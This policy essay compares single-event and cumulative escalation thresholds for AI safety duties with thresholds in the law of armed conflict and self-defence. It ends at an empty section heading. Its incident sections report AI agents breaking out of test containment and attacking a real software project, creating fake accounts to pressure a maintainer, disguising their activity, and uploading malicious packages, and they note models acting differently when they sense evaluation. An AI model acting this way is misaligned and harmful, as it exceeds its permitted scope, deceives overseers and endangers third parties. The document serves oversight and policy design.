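# Single-incident versus cumulative thresholds for escalating AI safety obligations

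## What an escalation threshold is and what it can count

Many government and company rules for advanced AI take effect only after something has happened. One such rule might require a developer to alert the authorities immediately after a single theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Another might require the developer to change its chatbot if harmful conversations, such as those in which the chatbot feeds a user's delusions, rise by a set amount over six months. No single conversation, however bad, triggers this second rule, because it depends on how many harmful conversations occur over time.

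Both rules contain an escalation threshold, a condition that, once met, moves a developer or a model to stricter duties or to a different legal or safety status. The theft rule has a single-event threshold, which one qualifying event can meet. When that event is an incident, the threshold is called a single-incident threshold. The chatbot rule has a cumulative threshold, which is met only when events, harms or progress add up to a set amount, usually within a set period. Such rules mostly bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact definition varies by law.

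### Five choices

Anyone who drafts a threshold has to settle what to count, over what period, on what evidence, who decides, and what follows.

Incidents come in degrees, so a rule has to specify which ones it counts. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a hazard (a dangerous condition inside a system), a situation (the hazard once the system meets the outside world), a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) and a harm event. A rule can count all four or only harm events. The unit also matters, because raw incident counts reflect the scale of use, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true rate of harm, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. If the chatbot rule counts harmful conversations, a surge of new users can meet its threshold even though the chatbot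 is no worse than before, whereas a surge alone could not meet a threshold based on the share of conversations that turn harmful.

A threshold that a single theft can meet needs no time window, but a threshold based on a total does, because the window's length determines which events can count together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. The procedure would group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, if they fall within about 30 days of each other. The window would be about 60 days where the common factor is a pattern of use or a group of users, and about 90 where the same behaviour appears in different companies' models, since reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate. EU rules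 for financial firms, which the paper uses as a precedent, have a rolling window of six months. A provision that determines which separate incidents count as one is called an aggregation rule.

The evidence for escalating can range from proof of harm to a failure to rule out danger. OpenAI used the weaker standard in August 2026. Its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards) has a top level called Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it tightened security on that basis. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI started with the weaker standard partly because of the limits of the tests.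 Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them does not establish that the model has it. The final decision is a judgement based on all the available evidence.

The developer usually makes that call. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains the Critical level, an internal group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Outsiders can interpret the same facts differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) took the attack as a sign that the company's models had already reached Critical. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High, and it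 later stated that Astra had no part in the attack. In other cases, the developer cannot make the call because it lacks the data. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company can match incidents involving its own model or software, but that spotting the same behaviour across several companies' models requires a central body with access to all their incident data.

Crossing a threshold may require only a report to a regulator, or it may require added safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs these safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A developer may also halt a release or pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards,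 on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company's stated reasons included both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra.

### Capability triggers and incident triggers

A capability trigger is a threshold that depends on what a model can do, as shown by tests or judged by experts. The finding about Astra concerned a capability of this sort. An incident trigger depends on something that has happened in training, testing or use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Either kind of trigger can be single-event or cumulative.

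| | Single event | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability trigger** | A model proves able to hack well-defended systems by itself | AI packs two years of research progress into one |
| **Incident trigger** | A thief copies a dangerous model's weights | Related incidents pile up within a set number of days |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, and a single finding can meet it. A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra from only a few days of test results.

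A threshold can also measure progress over time. Anthropic (2026) describes one in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is met when AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. The company clarified in April 2026 that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This would be hard to show by testing one model once, because the threshold concerns a rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement similarly includes new model generations arriving five times as fast for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, objects that such a threshold takes effect too late. It proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person two months.

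The theft of model weights is the clearest case of a single event triggering escalation. Gomez and colleagues would escalate at once if someone steals the weights of a model that could add significantly to the risk of misuse and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. They would do the same if an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if a developer can no longer be sure of its ability to correct a system or shut it down. All three are pre-harm triggers, which apply before anyone has confirmed harm. The precedent is the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

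Under the same proposal, assessors check whether an incident that falls short of this shares a cause with an earlier one within the 30, 60 or 90 days. If it does, they add up the harm and rate the whole cluster on a five-level severity scale, and a rating of 4 or 5 leads to escalation. Several incidents that would each rate a 3 can therefore lead to escalation when assessed together.

The chatbot rule needs a different kind of threshold. Harmful conversations happen at some level all the time, without a triggering event, so there may be no separate incidents to cluster. For ongoing harm like this, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a baseline and setting the threshold on departures from it, such as a sudden spike or a sustained increase over a defined window. They add that a usable baseline requires a lot of data, most of which developers hold.

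Capability triggers and incident triggers also detect different dangers. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and many of its cases involve systems built for a single purpose. Tests of frontier models would have flagged few of those cases. But a capability trigger can apply before anything has gone wrong. The two can overlap, since an incident may supply the evidence for a capability trigger, which is how the experts in Fortune used the Hugging Face attack.

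### If-then commitments

Most capability triggers in company safety frameworks are if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to stop if the safeguards are not ready. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy's original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

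To set a threshold, a company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. It identifies the capability that path depends on and uses it as the threshold. It then tests its models against the threshold at set points, typically before release but also during training and after release. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous today can still agree on what would show that it had become dangerous, and on what the company would then have to do.

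By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The frameworks therefore differ in how firmly they commit companies to act, and a few barely specify what would trigger action. Regulators have since adopted this approach. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

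### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold that applies before any incident does not have to measure capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives.

A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes stricter duties on its provider, when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but they recommend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because a company can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. The threshold is cumulative in that it counts all the operations used over the course of training, but it doesn't count incidents. A model can cross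 it without having harmed anyone or shown any dangerous ability, and no number of incidents brings a model closer to it.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled option but, when they wrote, the least usable, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. As a compromise, they propose that society or the company decide how much risk is tolerable, trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level helps set the capability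 threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on that threshold.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Whatever it counts, a threshold can produce a false alarm, which means it is met when the danger it stands for is absent. It can also produce a missed alarm, which means the danger is present but the threshold is met too late or not at all.

If the later tests had shown Astra to be less capable at hacking than OpenAI feared, the announcement of 7 August would have been a false alarm, and the company would have paused work unnecessarily. A missed alarm could occur if the theft rule applied only after confirmed harm. The developer can see that the weights have been stolen but not what the thieves do with them, so, as Gomez and colleagues argue, confirmation may come only after severe and irreversible damage has spread.

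Both errors have effects beyond the single case. The same authors note that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce confidence in the whole process, while delay lets avoidable harm spread. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. As a precaution, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The harm from a false alarm depends a good deal on what crossing the threshold triggers. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary pause in training can delay a company's work by weeks.

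People who weigh these errors differently tend to favour one of four designs. The first imposes stricter duties after a single qualifying event. In the second, developers and regulators add up events and escalate based on the total. The third combines these, so that some events trigger stricter duties immediately and the rest are added up. In the fourth, developers or outside reviewers judge the overall risk at regular intervals instead of using fixed thresholds.

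## How the law of armed conflict uses both designs

For decades, international law has used both single-event and cumulative thresholds to decide when the rules of war, known as international humanitarian law, apply. These rules take effect mainly during an armed conflict. A single hostile act can start an armed conflict between two states, while violence between a state and an armed group usually has to build up before it counts as one. Once a conflict exists, a state's forces may kill enemy fighters without warning and detain them without trial, but they also owe duties to prisoners, the wounded and civilians.

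A separate body of law governs when a state may use force at all. Under the UN Charter, a state that suffers an "armed attack" may use force in self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether several smaller attacks can together count as an armed attack.

### A single hostile act between states

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. Under Common Article 2, which appears in all four, they apply to declared wars and "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one side denies that there is a war. The previous conventions, from 1929, had no such provision, so governments could dispute whether they applied when nobody had declared war. Neither Italy nor Ethiopia declared war when Italy invaded in 1935. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026), in *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing*, cite an account of Red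 Cross delegates who could only watch as the Italian air force bombed hospitals. The drafters of 1949 therefore based the threshold for applying the conventions on what states do, regardless of what they call it.

The Conventions do not define "armed conflict". The usual definition comes from *Tadić*, a 1995 decision of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an international armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Conventions, holds that no minimum intensity applies. Its paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) says that a minor skirmish or an unanswered attack can be enough. This view, which lawyers call the first-shot theory, goes back to Jean Pictet's 1952 commentary on the Conventions,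 according to which neither the length of the fighting nor the number of deaths matters.

The main argument for such a low threshold is that it protects people sooner. Suppose two states are in a dispute and one captures one of the other's soldiers. Under the first-shot theory, the soldier is entitled to prisoner-of-war status at once. If the law required intense fighting, the soldier would not be entitled to that status until the fighting became intense.

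Even a small amount of force can start a conflict, but it must be a hostile act by a state, which excludes mistakes and acts by individuals who exceed their authority. Accidental fire between allies does not start a conflict between them, nor does a sale of weapons or a scuffle when coast guards board a foreign fishing vessel. Britain's military manual similarly excludes an accidental border crossing by soldiers and even the accidental bombing of another country. The ICRC reports that experts generally agree that a cyber operation with the physical effects of a conventional attack would start a conflict, but disagree about one that only disables digital infrastructure.

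### Violence that has to build up

For conflicts with armed groups, *Tadić* required "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Courts have since turned this into two conditions: the group must be organised, and the violence must be intense enough.

An organised group might have a command structure, a headquarters, control of some territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, or the ability to negotiate a ceasefire. Courts treat these as indicators and do not insist on any particular one. They assess intensity in the same way, and the ICRC lists the main indicators:

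- the number, duration and intensity of individual confrontations
- the weapons and munitions that the parties use
- the number of fighters and the types of forces involved
- deaths, injuries and displacement
- the extent of destruction
- the number of civilians who flee the fighting
- the involvement of the UN Security Council.

The law sets no minimum score or duration, so a brief burst of extreme violence could in principle qualify. But most of the indicators grow over time, and the ICRC considers it "extremely unlikely" that a single use of force would be enough. The smallest accepted case found by a committee of the International Law Association was a thirty-hour battle in Argentina between the army and organised militants, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights classified as an armed conflict. The threshold is cumulative but has no set number, so whoever applies it has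 to weigh different kinds of indicators against each other.

The ICRC also supports a kind of aggregation rule. If several groups fight the same government as a coalition, the ICRC would add their violence together, even when each group's violence is too limited to count as an armed conflict on its own. The rule would require evidence of coordination, such as joint operations, shared tasks or simultaneous attacks. A shared ideology or common enemy would not be enough. Without this rule, a coalition could stay below the threshold by dividing the fighting among its members.

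The legal status of armed conflict is harder to leave than to enter. A conflict with an armed group ends only when one side ceases to exist or the fighting stops lastingly, with no real risk that it will resume. A temporary drop below the original level of intensity is not enough.

### The dispute over the first shot

Some lawyers dispute that one shot is enough to start an armed conflict between states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States claimed wartime powers against terrorists anywhere in the world, and the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, asked a committee to establish what armed conflict means. The resulting *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) concluded that every armed conflict, including one between states, requires organised groups and fighting of some intensity.

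The committee relied mostly on how governments had described past clashes. In 2002 North and South Korean vessels exchanged fire for 21 minutes, killing four South Korean sailors and sinking a patrol boat. Officials and the press called it an "incident" or a "clash", and nobody reported it to the Security Council. Thai and Cambodian soldiers fought with rifles and rockets for about an hour in 2008, and neither government called it an armed conflict. When the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo but did not respond with force. The committee saw no armed conflict there either, because there had been no exchange of fighting.

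This evidence shows what governments say after a clash, when they may have non-legal reasons to play it down. The committee observed that, until 2001, states generally resisted admitting to armed conflict on their own territory because it looked like a loss of control. What governments write in advance supports the ICRC's position. Askary and Hosseinnejad note that the US Defense Department's manual counts any hostile action between two states' armed forces as armed conflict, regardless of duration or intensity. Several international tribunals have also endorsed the ICRC's position, so it is the better supported of the two, though practice is less uniform than the first-shot theory implies.

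On 3 January 2020, a US drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, when the United States and Iran were not openly fighting each other. Whether the strike started an armed conflict between the two countries depends on the threshold used. Under the first-shot theory, it did. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, accepted that conclusion but argued that human rights law was a better fit, since the people nearby had no idea that a war had begun. Under the International Law Association's test, a one-sided strike does not start an armed conflict.

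Askary and Hosseinnejad also conclude that no conflict began with the strike, but for a different reason. They would keep the first-shot theory for force used on the victim state's own territory, or against its ships and aircraft on the high seas. For an attack in a third country, they would require a declaration of war or a military response from the state whose soldier was killed. They worry that, because the law of armed conflict permits killing enemy soldiers, an attacker whose first strike creates a conflict can use that conflict to defend the strike. They call this "assassination-laundry". The danger is real, but under their rule a soldier wounded or captured abroad would lack the Conventions' protection until that soldier's own government escalated.

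Another proposal, by the lawyer T.D. Gill, would apply some protective rules from the first incident, and the full law of armed conflict only once the fighting became more intense or prolonged. After a minor clash, for example, each side would have to send prisoners home as soon as the incident ended, rather than hold them until the end of a war. Forces could target only people directly involved who posed a threat of death or serious injury.

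### Adding up attacks in self-defence

Self-defence has its own threshold, an armed attack. Under the accumulation of events doctrine, a series of related attacks can together meet that threshold even if none of them would alone. States have used this argument for decades to justify responding with force to repeated border raids.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, faced this question in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan waters and supported the contra rebels, and argued that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and excluded mere frontier incidents. It found Nicaragua responsible for several incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984, but had too little information to decide whether these amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed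 attack. It rejected the American defence on other grounds, including that neither country had mentioned asking the United States for help in self-defence. The Court therefore left open whether incidents can be added together.

It came up again in *Oil Platforms*, in which the International Court of Justice (2003) considered two US attacks on Iranian oil installations. The United States justified its October 1987 attack by citing a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, and a series of earlier incidents, including mines and gunfire at helicopters. The Court found insufficient proof that Iran had fired the missile. It then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for all the incidents, and asked whether the missile strike was an armed attack "either in itself or in combination with the rest". It concluded that the incidents did not qualify "even taken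 cumulatively".

Most of the incidents had failed to qualify on their own, for reasons other than size. The missile came from so far away that nobody could have aimed it at that particular ship. One of the damaged vessels was not flying a US flag. There was no persuasive evidence of the gunfire, and nobody had shown that the mines were meant for American ships. The Court did not explain how it would treat a series of small attacks all clearly aimed at one country.

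The second US attack, in April 1988, followed the mining of the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*, which injured ten sailors. The Court did not rule out that the mining of one military vessel could be enough to justify self-defence. But the evidence against Iran was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", so this justification also failed. The United States had again referred to a series of attacks. The Court noted that the mining was the only new attack on a US-flagged vessel since those used to justify the October operation, and considered whether it was sufficient by itself, in effect declining to count the earlier incidents again.

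Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, so even a proven armed attack would not have justified everything the United States did. The April operation destroyed two Iranian frigates as well as the platforms, which the Court considered disproportionate to the mining of a single ship without loss of life. These conditions limit how much force a state may use once an attack has met the threshold.

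In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court again referred to a series of cross-border attacks, this time against Uganda, but only to remark that Uganda's response had gone too far. *Aggregating Illegality*, an August 2026 Just Security article, reads the three cases as implicitly endorsing the doctrine, while acknowledging that its status remains contested. That reading is reasonable, because the Court would have had little reason to consider the incidents together if a series could never qualify. But the Court did not find in any of these cases that a series had reached the threshold, and it has not specified what must connect the incidents.

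The high threshold has critics too. *The Notion of 'Armed Attack' in the Nicaragua Judgment* (2012) quotes Rosalyn Higgins, who doubted that a state facing constant low-level military raids should have to decide whether they equal an attack by a foreign army. She suggested that the level of violence should instead limit the size of the response. Christine Gray answered that the Court wanted to keep other countries out of minor clashes. Proportionality would limit an outside power's response but would not stop it from joining in.

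### Cyber and hybrid attacks

Cyber operations have revived the doctrine, since many of them are frequent, disruptive and individually minor. *Low-Intensity Cyber Operations and Regulation of the Resort to Force* (Angela Morello, Lieber Institute, 2024) reviews governments' positions. France accepts that cyberattacks that individually fall below the threshold of an armed attack can together amount to one if their total effect is grave enough. NATO's leaders took a similar position in 2021. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies in cyberspace, would add up operations by one attacker, or by several acting in concert, given convincing evidence.

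Morello notes that in conventional fighting, states use the doctrine to combine acts that are each already a use of force but not grave enough to be an armed attack. In cyberspace, they can also include acts that would not traditionally count as force because they cause no destruction or injury. Singapore, for instance, allows that malicious cyber activity could be an armed attack in limited circumstances even if it causes no death or physical destruction. It is far from clear that the Court would agree, since it found in *Oil Platforms* that a series of doubtful incidents did not amount to an armed attack even when taken together.

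Paul Ducheine, a brigadier-general at NATO's Defense College, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026). He imagines three events on one day in 2031: a compromised Apple update disables mobile payments, ransomware stops trains across Europe, and sabotage cuts power in Stockholm. Probably none would be an armed attack on its own, but NATO adds together the effects, the victims and the attackers, and declares that its members may use force. The attackers would need to be sufficiently related, for instance through a coordinated campaign, and Ducheine concedes that this may be hard to establish. The scenario is useful mainly because it shows that an aggregation rule can involve separate decisions about whether to combine effects, victims and attackers. A rule that adds up only the harm one attacker does to one victim is much narrower than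 a rule that combines all three.

AI makes it harder to tell which incidents belong together. Just Security points out that AI agents may each leave a different technical signature, which obscures the link between an attack and the group or state behind it. AI also makes incidents harder to count. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent generated roughly 17,600 actions, which could count as one incident or as thousands.

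The same article proposes using accumulation for lesser wrongs, such as violations of a state's sovereignty. Canada already accepts that a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty even when no single one would. The main fear about accumulation, that it will give states more excuses to use force, largely does not apply here because a violation of sovereignty does not by itself entitle the victim to use force.

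### Whether the consequences explain the thresholds

That argument suggests more generally that the height of a threshold should depend on the consequences of crossing it. A low threshold makes sense when the new status mainly protects people, because a false alarm then does little damage. The threshold should be higher when the status permits violence, since a false alarm can get people killed. The existing rules only partly fit this principle.

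| Status | What meets the threshold | Main protections and limits | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed conflict between states** | One hostile act, on the ICRC's view | Prisoner-of-war status; protection of civilians and the wounded | Killing enemy soldiers; detention until active hostilities end |
| **Armed conflict with an armed group** | Organisation and sufficient intensity | Humane treatment; a smaller set of treaty rules | Military force beyond ordinary policing |
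| **Armed attack** | A grave use of force, perhaps a series | Necessity and proportionality | Force in self-defence |

Self-defence fits best, because crossing that threshold permits force that would otherwise be illegal. Conflict between states fits less well, because its threshold is the lowest of all, yet crossing it both permits killing and protects prisoners. This is why the strike on Soleimani caused such difficulty.

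Conflicts with armed groups are the hardest to explain this way. The article of the Geneva Conventions that covers them sets minimum protections, so the principle would seem to favour a low threshold. A 2016 post on Just Security argues for one, using the example of a minor border skirmish in which a state and an armed group each capture one fighter. It argues that both prisoners should have a right to humane treatment under the Conventions. On this view, the law of armed conflict only prohibits things, and human rights law can still forbid a killing that the law of armed conflict allows. However, the post acknowledges that some militarily active states deny that human rights law restricts their targeting abroad, which makes this safeguard weaker than it looks.

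There are other reasons for the higher threshold. During the 1949 negotiations, several delegations wanted to exclude riots and banditry. Governments also feared that applying the rules would give rebels a legal status. And a group without a command structure could hardly make its members obey the rules. The principle is therefore more convincing as advice for drafting thresholds than as an account of how these ones arose. Gill's proposal follows the principle most closely, because it sets different thresholds for different consequences within a single legal regime.

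### What carries over to AI

Most AI thresholds impose duties on a developer and do not authorise anyone to use force, which weakens the case for setting every threshold high. A single event could reasonably trigger a duty to preserve records or notify a regulator. A government power to shut down a model or take control of its weights is closer to self-defence, and would justify a higher threshold and a separate test of whether the response is proportionate. A duty such as pausing training for a long period falls somewhere between the two.

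Excluding mistakes makes sense between states, where the threshold is meant to identify hostility, but it does not suit AI, where an accident may be the clearest sign of danger. OpenAI did not intend the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a rule limited to deliberate acts by the developer would not have covered it. A single-incident threshold for AI needs another way to exclude trivial cases, such as considering the severity of what the model did or whether the developer still had control.

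AI safety rules also need a different test for which incidents to count together. The law on coalitions and cyberattacks uses coordination among attackers, but a faulty model can cause the same harm in thousands of unrelated conversations. A better test is a shared technical cause, which Gomez and colleagues propose and which resembles the root-cause rules in finance.

Lawmakers should be especially reluctant to copy how states decide whether they have crossed a threshold. No central authority classifies armed conflicts. The parties make their own assessments, and the ICRC makes an independent one, which it sometimes keeps confidential. Courts may rule much later, if at all. The judgment in *Oil Platforms* came fifteen years after the second attack. A national AI law can avoid much of this by naming a regulator to decide and setting a deadline. This would be harder in an international agreement,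 because governments would first have to accept the decision-maker.

The rule for ending a conflict with an armed group is easier to apply to AI safety. If a developer's incident count falls below the threshold for a month, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the drop may be due to chance. Stricter duties could remain in force until there is evidence that the cause of the incidents is gone.

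## The case for acting on a single event

The argument for single-event thresholds in AI, like the first-shot theory in the law of armed conflict, starts from the danger of delay. Some harms are irreversible, and there may be little time to prevent them. One event can also prove that a kind of failure is possible, and a company will find it harder to dispute a clear single-event threshold than a running total.

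### Irreversible harm

A cumulative threshold makes sense only if society can tolerate the events that count towards it. This is often plausible for the chatbot rule, because most harmful conversations do limited damage and the company can change the chatbot after too many. It is much less plausible for stolen weights. The developer cannot retrieve the copies, so a rule that required three thefts would offer no protection against the first.

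Economists have a formal version of this argument. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose value is uncertain. They showed that if development is irreversible and better information may arrive later, keeping the option open has a value of its own.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds. Suppose each incident has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the first was harmless, and a precaution would prevent all further incidents. Under a rule that requires three incidents before acting, two more must occur, and the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophe is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). Acting after the first incident is then worthwhile on average if the precaution costs less than about a tenth of what the catastrophe would cost. If the chance per incident is 0.1%, the precaution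 must cost less than about 0.2% of that amount.

The argument from irreversibility works only for events that could have ended in catastrophe, and for most AI incidents nobody knows the real probability. Precautions can also be hard to undo. The argument therefore favours early measures that a regulator or company can later lift, such as a temporary pause or tighter limits on access to a model. It supports a permanent ban after one event much less strongly.

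### The test of July 2026

A British test shows how little time there can be to act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, was testing how well models could hack simulated computer networks. To find the limits of their ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

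In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. This is called a supply-chain attack because anyone who later installs the software also installs the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages, some with harmful contents. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

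The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it only on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If staff had needed a second attack before they could stop the tests, they would have had to leave the agents running until one occurred.

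### What one event can prove

A single event can disprove the assumption that a failure does not happen, even though it cannot show how common the failure is. Before the July incident, AISI had seen no clear need to tell models not to deceive outsiders, because developers already train them to behave as intended. Afterwards, it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new", but could not say how likely it was in other settings.

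A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the problem recurred in other runs. The researchers recreated the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued the task with simulated tools, so it could not affect anyone. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

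Six of the seven models compared here, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers excluded an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. They also suspect that one newer Claude model attacked less partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation. The replays are therefore good evidence of a wider weakness, but not of how often it would appear in ordinary use.

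An investigation can also show that a failure is rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Automated searches can miss incidents, however. An earlier one overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and which the company discovered only in August.

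Investigators also have to establish what an event is evidence of. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. In Martin's view, the incidents shared a lack of monitoring. This is a good reason to investigate a first event before choosing a remedy, since a ban on one model would do little if the main fault lay in how companies run their tests.

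### The incident definitions in US state laws

Single-event thresholds are also harder to dispute than cumulative ones, provided that the event is clearly defined. A company can contest a cumulative total by questioning which incidents belong together, how long the window should be, or how to weigh one harm against another.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, shows how difficult this is to achieve. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

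- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

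A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

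The words "single incident" exclude some large harms. If a model's cyberattack on one hospital killed 30 people and its attack on another killed 30 more, neither attack would meet the threshold alone, even if the same flaw caused both. A lawyer could argue that the two attacks were one incident, since the law does not define the word, but the law has no aggregation rule to settle the question.

New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both have the same four kinds of incident and the same figures for catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

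The three state laws differ on incidents mainly in their reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting from reasonable belief. Reasonable belief is a better starting point than a final determination because a company cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

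### The European definitions

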